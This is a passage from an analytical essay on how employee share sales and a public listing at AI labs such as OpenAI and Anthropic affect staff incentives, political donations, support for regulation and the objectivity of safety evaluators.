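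One more signature among 700 barely changed the chance of rescuing the sale, so an employee who thought only of her shares could have left the signing to others. Money may explain why so many employees wanted Altman back, but pressure to sign, fear, solidarity or anger at the board better explains why almost everyone signed.

Signing the letter also carried little risk of unemployment. Staff wrote in it that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for all of them, according to Gulf News. Salesforce offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and joined it, according to Fortune (2023). But a job at Microsoft would not by itself have restored the value of their OpenAI shares. Staff who cared most about those shares would have wanted to threaten to leave without having to do it, and in the end they did not have to leave.

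All but about 45 employees signed the letter, which suggests that the chance to sell was not essential to their decision. If a two-year rule like the one in OpenAI's 2024 sale excluded a quarter of the staff, about 190 people, from the 2023 sale, then at least 145 of them signed anyway. They may still have wanted to protect shares they hoped to sell later, so this is evidence against the pending sale being the main reason staff signed, but not against financial motives in general.

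Staff were also not choosing between a safety delay and a higher share price. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker notes. Staff could have supported more safety testing and still thought the board had behaved badly.

The episode is better evidence that a pending sale can align staff with investors. Both groups stood to lose if Altman stayed away, and Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the staff letter. The directors were supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, but they could not run the company without its staff. If the directors had waited to remove Altman until the buyers had paid, employees who sold would have had their cash whether or not he returned. They would still have held valuable shares, but would have had one less reason to demand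 his return.

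## Are staff who have sold shares more willing to support regulation?

A law that slows an AI lab down would probably cost its shareholders money. An employee who has sold some of her shares would lose less from it, so she should be less inclined to oppose it.

### What a law would cost her

Suppose a law would cut the lab's share price by a fifth. The researcher with $30 million of shares would lose $6 million, or $5.2 million if she had already sold $4 million of shares. If she thinks in dollars, she will want the law only if it is worth more to her than she would lose, counting her own safety and whatever she would pay to protect other people. The sale therefore changes her mind only if she values the law at between $5.2 million and $6 million. If she could sell all $20 million of her vested shares, her loss would fall to $2 million, so a sale that large could change the minds of far more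 people in her position.

Her own support for the law would cost her far less, since one person rarely decides the outcome. If a donation from her raised the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000, her expected loss on her shares would be $600 before the sale and $520 after it. That $80 difference is trivial compared with the donation itself. If selling shares makes staff more supportive, it must be mainly because it changes what they think of the law or gives them money to spend on politics.

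Some laws might raise the share price. A lab that already tests its models thoroughly may find a testing law cheap to obey, while smaller rivals struggle to comply. Its staff would then have a financial reason to support the law, and selling shares would weaken that reason. Molly White, a critic of the tech industry, sees the political fight over AI as reflecting the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If she is right, Anthropic employees who back strict rules may be raising the value of their own shares.

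Venture capital investors, at least, have treated regulation as a threat. In September 2024 the National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms, asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill setting safety rules for the most advanced AI models. The association said it was writing on behalf of funds that make high-risk, long-term investments in young companies (NVCA, 2024).

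### Experiments that gave people shares

People who choose to buy shares differ from people who don't, so comparing their politics shows little about how owning shares affects political views. Two field experiments avoided this problem by assigning investments at random.

In an experiment reported in *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election and rewarded them for trading actively for up to seven weeks. The participants received no political messages, but they shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

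Jha and Shayo concluded that this happened because people who held the assets became less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict, not because they stood to gain directly from voting a particular way. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects.

Owning assets seems to have changed how people thought about peace, even though their own votes could barely affect the assets' value. Owning shares in a lab might likewise change how an employee thinks about regulation.

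In the other experiment, described in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) divided a national sample in England among several treatments and gave participants substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Investing in stocks moved people to the right on questions such as merit and equality, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. In an earlier draft, Margalit and Shayo (2017) reported that 62% of participants had never invested in the stock market, and that investing increased support for specific policies, such as privatising national insurance.

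The English result suggests that shareholders may become warier of regulation in general. The Israeli result suggests another possibility, because participants there came to favour a policy that might prevent a disaster. An AI employee who thinks an accident could destroy her company might support a safety law partly to protect the value of her shares.

Neither result shows what happens when someone sells, because both experiments gave assets to people who did not have them. A tender offer instead removes part of a holding that an employee may have had for years, and her opinions could easily stay the same after she sells. According to an early version of *Valuing Peace*, the researchers also randomised how much people received and when they had to sell, which is closer to a tender offer. But if the change in votes did not depend on a direct financial incentive, there is little reason to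 expect that selling would reverse it.

Selling could even reinforce the English effect, because an employee who puts her proceeds into a stock market fund, perhaps for the first time, becomes more familiar with markets. The experiments also involved far less money than AI staff have at stake, and no participant depended on the companies for a job.

### The SB 1047 letter

In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, so some of them stood to benefit personally.

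OpenAI opposed the bill, so its current staff who signed were contradicting their employer. Anthropic's staff were much closer to their employer's position, since the company gave tentative support to an amended version in a letter to the governor, Gavin Newsom (Fortune, 2026). Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it would stifle innovation.

The signatories' chances to sell shares had varied widely by company. Anthropic did not hold its first staff buyback until the following year. OpenAI had already held three sales, so some of its signatories may have had cash from them, but its sale to SoftBank came later. Google and Meta were listed companies whose staff could sell vested shares on most trading days. Anthropic's signatories supported regulation without a company share sale. To learn whether a sale makes support more likely, we would need to know how many people at each company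 could have signed and which of them had sold shares.

### Donations in the 2026 midterms

Political donations cost money, so they show more commitment than a signature does. US election filings also record the donor's name and employer.

Much of the money went to super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which tech executives and investors launched in August 2025, wants lighter regulation. Public First and Guardrails Alliance support candidates who want stricter safety rules. But Leading the Future and Public First both back some safeguards and agree on parts of child protection.

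Most of the money staff gave directly to campaigns went to two candidates, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost a congressional primary in June 2026. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress in San Francisco. The figures below come from the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which analysed filings from January 2025 to June 2026, and from Fearn (2026), which reported on the donations to Guardrails Alliance.

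| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25m |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1m |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2m |
| Daniel Ziegler, Anthropic | Dream NYC, a pro-Bores group | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores' campaign | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic employees | Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 |
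| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | Over $215,000 |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, OpenAI | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores' campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |
| Kate Woolverton, Google DeepMind | Public First | $250,000 |

At Anthropic, the staff, the chief executive and the company were on the same side. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that none of it was used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who donated to Public First was therefore unlikely to annoy her managers, and her gift is weak evidence of whether she felt free to disagree with them.

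The gifts from OpenAI's staff are better evidence of independence, because the donors were opposing a network that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was funding. OpenAI says that it has never donated to a super PAC and that employees who give money speak only for themselves. That policy gave staff some protection, although it also covered Brockman's gifts.

But the 17 who donated to Wiener were only about 0.4% of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed in 2025. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs. We can't infer from their donations what most staff think about regulation.

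OpenAI's staff may have influenced the election more by objecting inside the company than by donating. In the dispute Lovely described, over Brockman's political giving, Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He told staff in the autumn that he no longer would, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). An internal revolt was part of the reason, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The cancelled gift was about 40 times the total donations from OpenAI staff in the table. Employees did not need cash from a share sale to object, though having it may have made some of them less afraid to.

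### Did share sales pay for the donations?

No published source links either the SB 1047 letter or the donations to a share sale. The donors Curi spoke to said they mainly feared that industry money would silence candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* comes closest to making the link, suggesting that very high pay has left staff with a lot of spare money. It also points to effective altruism, a movement with many followers in the San Francisco Bay Area that encourages people to give where they think it will do the most good.

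Most donors would not have needed to sell shares to make their donations, because someone on an AI lab's salary can afford the amounts involved. The law limits direct gifts to $7,000 per candidate across a primary and a general election, and Transformer found that the median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 in total by the end of March 2026.

Some super PAC donations, by contrast, were larger than most employees could afford from salary alone. Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic engineer, gave Public First $999,900, and Transformer lists gifts of $250,000 or more from four of his colleagues besides Amodei, the chief executive. Lofgren and those four colleagues account for nearly three quarters of the $4.3 million it records from Anthropic staff other than Amodei. Some of the money probably came from selling shares in Anthropic or a previous employer.

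The timing of donations is consistent with share sales making staff more willing to support regulation. Public First raised about $3.4 million between April and June 2026, a few months after Anthropic's staff sold shares, and much of it came from the company's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Ziegler's support for Dream NYC also grew from an initial $50,000 to $790,000 by the end of June. But Bores' primary was in June, so donors had good reason to give that spring whether or not they had sold shares.

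Even if share sales paid for these gifts, selling may not have changed anyone's views. Someone who has wanted AI regulation for years could afford a large donation after receiving $2.6 million in cash, without supporting regulation any more strongly than before. The same cash would also let a colleague who opposes regulation donate against it. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). His gift doesn't establish his position on AI law, but it does show that wealth from one lab can fund different political causes.

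So share sales could add to the money on both sides of the regulation debate, and the balance would depend on who holds the most shares. Rank-and-file donors at these labs have mostly favoured regulation, but founders and senior executives usually own far more shares than researchers do. The Brockmans' $25 million was several times what all the other OpenAI and Anthropic donors in the table gave combined.

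Google's staff have long been able to sell their vested shares, so their donations offer a rough test of whether being able to sell is enough to make staff more willing to support regulation. Transformer's tracker for Google employees records only about $274,000 in donations. Even with Woolverton's $250,000, which that total leaves out, Google's staff gave about a tenth as much as Anthropic's, although Google is a far larger company. The comparison is crude because most Google employees don't work on advanced AI and may care less about these laws. It still suggests that who a lab hires and how rich they become matter more than whether they can sell.

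### A comparison that would settle it

OpenAI's two-year rule could also be used to test this. A researcher could compare donations by staff who only just qualified for the October 2025 sale with donations by staff who only just missed out, in the six months before and after the sale.

Suppose the proportion of staff who gave to groups favouring AI regulation rose from 1% to 4% among those eligible to sell shares and from 1% to 3% among the rest. The approaching election would explain most of the increase among eligible staff, and the sale might explain the remaining percentage point. If eligible staff also gave more to unrelated causes, the most likely reason for that extra point would be that they had more cash. If they gave more only to groups favouring AI regulation, selling might have changed their views or made them less afraid to express them.

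Outsiders could attempt a version of this, since election filings are public and many employees post their start dates online. They would not know who had sold, but they could compare staff who were allowed to sell with those who weren't. The bigger problem is that so few people donate. If 0.4% of 2,000 eligible staff donated, that would be eight people, and a rise to 16 could easily be chance.

An anonymous survey would work better. The company, or an independent researcher it trusted, could ask both groups about a specific bill before and after a sale. This would also identify staff who became more opposed to regulation. Signing a petition or answering a survey costs nothing, so a change in either would be harder to attribute to extra cash. Anthropic could still run such a survey around the end of its lock-up, comparing employees who have many vested shares to sell with similar colleagues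 who have few.

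## Do shares bias judgements about safety, and does selling correct it?

In 2024, Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued that AI companies should avoid a conflict of interest by paying their risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Like most of their colleagues, evaluators are paid largely in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns of a danger could therefore lose a huge sum, which gives her a financial reason to understate the risks.

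A tender offer lets an evaluator sell some of her shares, but selling them will improve her judgement only if her bias depends on how much she holds.

### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

Deciding who counts as a risk evaluator is probably a bigger obstacle to Scholl's proposal than cost. Staff who test models for dangerous abilities clearly count, but so do the executives who make the final decision, and they usually own far more shares. One participant in the discussion of the proposal estimated that replacing the share pay of 1,000 mid-level engineers and researchers would take about $600 million a year, or $600,000 each. At that rate, replacing it for 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year.

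The best objection in that discussion was that shares make a warning more believable. If an evaluator calls for stopping a release even though she will lose money, she must mean it. Her colleagues may also trust her more if the company pays her the way it pays them. They would see her as one of their own and might accept a decision that costs all of them money.

The reply was that a sound process would not depend on the evaluator's loyalty or her losses. She would estimate the risk as objectively as she could, and the company would then take steps it had decided on in advance. The person who had raised the objection agreed, but did not expect AI companies to have such a process, and still concluded that these companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

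Much depends on whether evaluators fail to give warnings or companies fail to act on them. Suppose a lab's evaluators assess 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and owning shares makes an evaluator slower to give a warning.

| | Evaluator with cash pay | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous models | 90 | 60 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe models | 90 | 45 |
| Proportion of warnings that are correct | 50% | 57% |
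| Proportion of approved models that are dangerous | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The shareholder's warnings are slightly more reliable than those of the evaluator paid in cash, as the objection predicts, but her approvals are much less reliable. The company would stop 54 dangerous models if it acted on 90% of the shareholder's warnings, or on only 60% of the other evaluator's. In this example, shares therefore help only if they make the company at least one and a half times as likely to act on a warning. If shares made her miss only a few more dangerous models, a small gain in her colleagues' trust would be enough to make up for it.

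Companies do ignore their own watchdogs. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, had an internal group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron even though its members were insiders, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recount in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006).

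Owning shares probably makes an employee's warning less convincing to people outside the company. The public can't easily tell what is good for an AI company's share price, and many people suspect that talk of extinction is marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he gained credibility from having no Anthropic shares, rather than from having many to lose.

A capped sale hardly affects this argument. After selling $4 million of her $30 million in shares, the researcher would still lose over $5 million if a warning cut the share price by a fifth. The warning would cost her enough to impress her colleagues, and she would still have a strong reason not to give it.

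### Why Joe Carlsmith took the shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He also acknowledged that holding shares could make him less inclined to push for anything that would hurt the company commercially.

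Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares. Carlsmith granted that the conflict of interest was real. Shares might distort an employee's beliefs about a model's safety, he said, or she might see the danger clearly and still put her interests as a shareholder ahead of the world's. He thought refusing the shares would do a lot to prevent both, although an employee with a cash salary may also avoid annoying the people who pay her.

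He accepted the shares because the money was too much to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and it would also give him security, let him fund his own projects and help him support a family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to keep thinking about the question and to sell or give up the shares if he changed his mind.

Carlsmith was also unsure what rule to recommend for everyone. A company could pay safety staff the same total in cash. But if safety staff were expected to refuse shares and got no extra cash in return, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on capabilities instead.

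His main safeguard was to arrange his life so that he would be financially comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost value. Selling shares makes that easier.

Carlsmith already owned shares in other AI companies, and noted that they create a similar but less direct conflict. An employee who sells her lab's shares and buys a technology fund still profits from the industry's growth. But her judgement about one model's safety will barely affect the fund's value, while it might noticeably change her lab's.

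An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post was less worried about the shares. The employee could not remember ever thinking about them when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and believed that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job were much larger sources of bias. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

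The employee had pledged half of the shares to charity and pointed out that this left a different conflict. Many colleagues planned to donate to similar causes, so those causes would benefit from Anthropic's success whatever happened to one person's shares. Selling would not remove that conflict either, because someone who sold everything could still hope the share price would rise and increase the value of her colleagues' donations.

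Family ties can have the same effect. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on AI risk, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In April 2024, Scholl asked him whether he was trying to reduce his conflict of interest, for example by converting shares into cash. Karnofsky (2024) answered in the discussion of *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares. He thought selling would make little difference because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He also noted that her shares carried important voting rights. Safety-minded founders who sell such shares to remove a conflict may give up some of their power to make the company act cautiously.

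### How honest people become biased

In a 2006 paper, Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for their explanation of how conflicts of interest affect people who don't intend to cheat. These people give more weight to evidence that suits them, look harder for flaws in evidence that doesn't, and sincerely believe the conclusion they reach.

Bias can build gradually. In the paper's example, an auditor lets a client use a barely acceptable accounting practice. The next year, the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the fourth year, the auditor is helping to hide what both of them have done. The same could happen to a risk evaluator who approves a borderline model and then has to judge a slightly more dangerous one. Selling her shares would not free her from having to defend her earlier approvals.

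The 2006 paper reviews other people's research and proposes a theory. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) describe three experiments of their own. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for a potential outside investor.

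Participants who imagined being the company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those who imagined being the investor's auditors approved them 21% of the time. Imagining a different client changed some of their judgements even though nobody's pay depended on the verdict. The participants also had good reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction.

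The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. They were negotiating over a fictional company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the experts' figure.

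The sellers' agents put the company's value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had a reason to be accurate and nobody to impress, so they probably believed their estimates. They also had little idea how biased they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. An Anthropic employee who honestly reports noticing no influence from their shares may therefore still be influenced by them.

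### Does a smaller stake mean less bias?

The second experiment also varied how the agents earned money. Some received a fixed $9. Others earned more if their client got a better price, or hoped the client would reward them with further business. Moore and colleagues expected the agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but the agents' private estimates did not differ significantly.

In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, but the bias remained. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been chance. Working on someone's behalf was apparently enough to bias the agents, even though their valuations didn't affect their pay. A risk evaluator paid in cash would still be working on her company's behalf, so she might still be biased.

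The experiments are much weaker evidence that money makes no difference. The second had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, and their estimates varied widely. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, pay would have had to change the gap between buyers' and sellers' agents by about $8 million for the effect to be statistically significant. The average gap was only $7.8 million, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. The agents also stood to gain only a few dollars, so their estimates are weak evidence of how having $30 million at stake would affect someone's judgement.

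According to the 2006 paper, some studies find that accounting firms judge a client more leniently when it also pays them large consulting fees, but other researchers dispute this. The paper also cites ample evidence that gifts and sponsorship from drug companies bias doctors. These gifts can be as small as free meals and samples, so a financial stake may not have to be large to bias judgement.

The table shows how much of the researcher's bias a sale would remove, depending on where the bias comes from. As before, she has $0.5 million in savings and $30 million in shares, and pays 35% tax on what she sells.

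| If her bias is proportional to... | Reduction after selling $4m | Reduction after selling $20m |
|---|---|---|
| The dollars she would lose if the price fell by a fifth | 13% | 67% |
| How much that loss would hurt (log scale) | 10% | 59% |
| How much a total collapse would hurt (log scale) | 46% | 87% |

If her bias comes from owning any shares at all, neither sale reduces it, because she still owns at least $10 million worth. If it comes from working for the company, it would remain even if she were paid only in cash.

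Most safety decisions concern a delay, a restriction or another round of testing, which might lower the share price but would not destroy the company. A capped sale would remove at most about an eighth of the financial bias in those decisions. It could help much more with a decision to abandon AI development altogether, which is also where a frightened shareholder might do the most harm.

Max Bazerman, one of the psychologists behind this research, advised the US Securities and Exchange Commission against relying on training or sanctions to make auditors independent. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, he argued that "the only way to solve this problem is to eliminate the conflicts of interest." If that applies to AI labs, selling a fifth of their vested shares is not enough to make employees independent.

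Nelson, a critic of this sweeping remedy, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their experiments give good reason to expect some bias at AI labs, but don't show that reducing a very large stake is useless.

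### Who joins and who leaves

Even if selling shares didn't change any employee's judgement, it could change who works at a lab. Reports that about 75 OpenAI staff each sold $30 million of shares showed engineers across the industry how much they might earn there. Some of the people this attracts will care about safety, but they may care less than those who joined when the shares seemed unlikely to be worth much.

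Anthropic's leaders seem to have had this worry. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. All candidates have a culture interview with a member of staff, and one applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero.

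Accounts of the question differ. Some applicants remembered only a general discussion of safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee told Axios that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question was not originally part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held a culture interview "since day one", but the question may well have been added later.

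The question is probably a poor filter. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Other applicants will learn what to say from posts like this. Some already pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and the salaries justify the expense. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer, before any shares, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

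Anthropic used to ask about money in a more demanding way. Ivan Vendrov, who worked there for a time in 2022 and 2023, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) that a recruiter asked whether he wanted to pledge two thirds of his shares to charity, and said all the co-founders had done so. He was writing from memory and gives only the gist. A binding pledge would reveal more about someone's motives than an interview answer, because a person who had come mainly for the money would lose by making it.

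Rapid hiring can change a company's culture more than departures do. Suppose a lab has 500 employees, 80% of whom joined mainly because of safety, and grows to 5,000. If 30% of the new hires joined for the same reason, the proportion falls to 35%. If half of the original safety-minded staff then sell their shares and leave, and 30% of their replacements are motivated mainly by safety, the proportion falls only slightly further, to 32%. The departures could still matter a lot, because early employees often hold senior positions and teach newcomers what the company expects.

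Anthropic has grown at about that scale. It now has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, around half of the staff joined around or after the early 2026 share sale. Few of them can have sold shares privately, and those who came for the money were probably more interested in the approaching listing than in tender offers.

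Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, parts of which have since turned against it. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could also succeed commercially. At the listing, Dario Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

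Five people are a small sample of a company that size, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Growth, competition and new commercial work could have strained the culture even if nobody had sold shares. The company's statements describe its intentions, so they can't show whether its staff still act on them.

Anthropic's decisions are a better guide, but they are hard to interpret. Axios notes that Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, which lost it government contracts, and limited access to its Mythos model because of the hacking risk. A company whose employees own shares can evidently make choices that look expensive. But after the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app became the most popular in US app stores, so the refusal may not have cost shareholders anything overall.

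We don't yet know whether Anthropic's listing will lead early staff to leave. Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day the shares began trading, when many employees were about to become millionaires on paper. The lock-up still limits what they can sell. Bernstein found that skilled inventors were more likely to leave companies that went public. This suggests that some Anthropic employees will leave once they can sell freely, but it doesn't show whether the most safety-minded will leave first.

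### Fears about the strongest models

Owning shares has not stopped AI employees from worrying about safety. Five days after Anthropic listed, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

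Most of the worried employees must own shares or be earning them, which is evidence against the idea that a large holding keeps people from seeing danger. But we don't know how many employees are worried, or whether the worried ones would have become so sooner if they had owned nothing. Employees also see test results that outsiders don't, and alarming enough results could overcome a substantial bias.

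The bias might show up in what staff want to do about the danger. Mills describes a debate over three options: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products to a limited group of customers, or no longer training more powerful models. These would affect the share price very differently. A lab that kept a model to itself could still use it to speed up its own research, and narrower products would still bring in revenue, but stopping training would threaten the growth that investors are paying for. An employee with millions of dollars in shares could be sincerely alarmed and still find the arguments for the first two options more convincing than she would if she owned none.

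## Which ways of paying staff and letting them sell would loosen the tie most?

A lab that wanted such an employee to weigh those choices without thinking of her shares could let her sell more of them or pay her in something else. A capped tender offer directly reduces only one of her four ties, her vested shares, so a plan that reduces the other three may loosen her ties to the lab's growth more than a bigger sale would.

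Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a useful comparison, because it replaced private sales with a public market.

### What Anthropic's staff could sell, and when

Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion of stock at the offer price of $83 a share (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). That averages about $44 million each, but the typical employee had much less. By one estimate, up to 2,800 of the 5,300 staff had more than $10 million (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), so at least 2,500 had $10 million or less.

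Cameron also cites company filings showing that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, these were worth about $235 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options, so the $232 billion probably covers much the same awards. Such totals normally include unvested awards.

Press accounts disagree about when staff and other insiders may sell. Fore writes that non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day. In the company's filing of 10 November, the 10% cap applied collectively to non-founder directors and officers and to current and former employees and consultants, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The final prospectus set the group's limit at 315 million shares, MarketWatch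 reports. Those shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price, nearly four times what OpenAI bought back in August. Nobody outside the company knows how many the group sold.

Sources also disagree about the fourth of the later release dates. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, found one summary that put it on 2 February 2027 and another that put it on 26 February. The November filing set the four releases at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. The last falls on 2 February if the count starts on 18 November, when Anthropic set its price. MarketWatch takes the same date from the prospectus, so 26 February looks like a mistake.

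| Date | Most that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million shares (non-founder staff, directors and consultants) |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| 17 May 2027, or two days after first-quarter results if earlier | 3 billion |
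| Further dates until November 2027 | The rest |

The four winter releases are probably mainly for investors. EconoTimes says they cover "other restricted shares", and Lee reports that 129 million of the first 303 million are Class N shares, non-voting shares that belong mostly to Anthropic's business partners. Fore reports that non-founder staff can sell another 35% after the 2026 results.

If the same percentages apply to each person, the researcher with $30 million of shares could sell $3 million on the first day and another $10.5 million after the results, assuming a constant price. Her exposure would fall by 45%, to $16.5 million. Her loss from a collapse would then be 1.02 on the log scale, compared with 2.24 after the tender offer that let her sell $4 million.

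### What a listing solves and what it leaves

A listing largely ends the company's control over who can sell. Once shares leave the lock-up, their owner can sell them through a broker, and the company can't exclude a critic by leaving her off a list of sellers. Anthropic's former staff could sell from the first day, alongside current staff. Later they may have an advantage, because listed companies usually let current staff trade only in the weeks after each set of results, while someone who has left and knows nothing confidential can generally sell on any day.

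But a listing doesn't loosen the tie created by unvested shares and future grants. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic after its listing gives up the same unvested shares as she would have a month before it, and her managers still decide what she receives next year.

It also lets her watch the share price every day. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and at $111.78 on 2 December, according to Lee. A holding worth $44 million at the offer price gained about $15 million in that week. Lee attributes such swings partly to the small number of shares on the market, about 8.6% of the total, so the swings may shrink as the lock-up ends.

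When a listed lab decides to delay a model, its share price can move within minutes, and many traders know too little about the company to tell a sensible delay from a failure. A listing therefore probably strengthens the short-term pressure that Stein described, though it also removes the company's power to exclude people.

### Higher caps and a fixed calendar

A private lab can raise its sale cap without going public. OpenAI's increase from $10 million to $30 million would have let the researcher sell all $20 million of her vested shares. A cap of that size would let most ordinary staff sell all their vested shares, but an executive with $300 million in vested shares could sell only a tenth of them, and executives have the most influence over whether to release a model.

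Raising the cap further would do little to loosen the tie for people who don't want to sell. Few of OpenAI's sellers reached the $30 million cap. Those who keep their shares tend to be the most optimistic about the company, and their judgement may most need correcting. A higher cap would also make it harder for the company to keep staff, since those with less stock have less reason to stay.

A fixed sale calendar would loosen a different tie by assuring employees that they could still sell if they resigned or spoke out. The company would publish its sale dates in advance and write into its share agreements that current and former staff may sell on the same terms, including the same cap and priority. OpenAI did part of this in June 2024, when it gave former staff the same cap but let current staff sell first. Anthropic's lock-up comes closer, because the company set the dates in advance and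 included former staff from the start.

Private companies have good reason to avoid such a promise because they can't be sure of finding buyers. In a bad year, a lab would have to cancel the sale or use its own cash when it had least to spare. It could instead promise only to treat staff equally whenever a sale takes place, which would put little burden on the lab and still remove most of the threat to critics.

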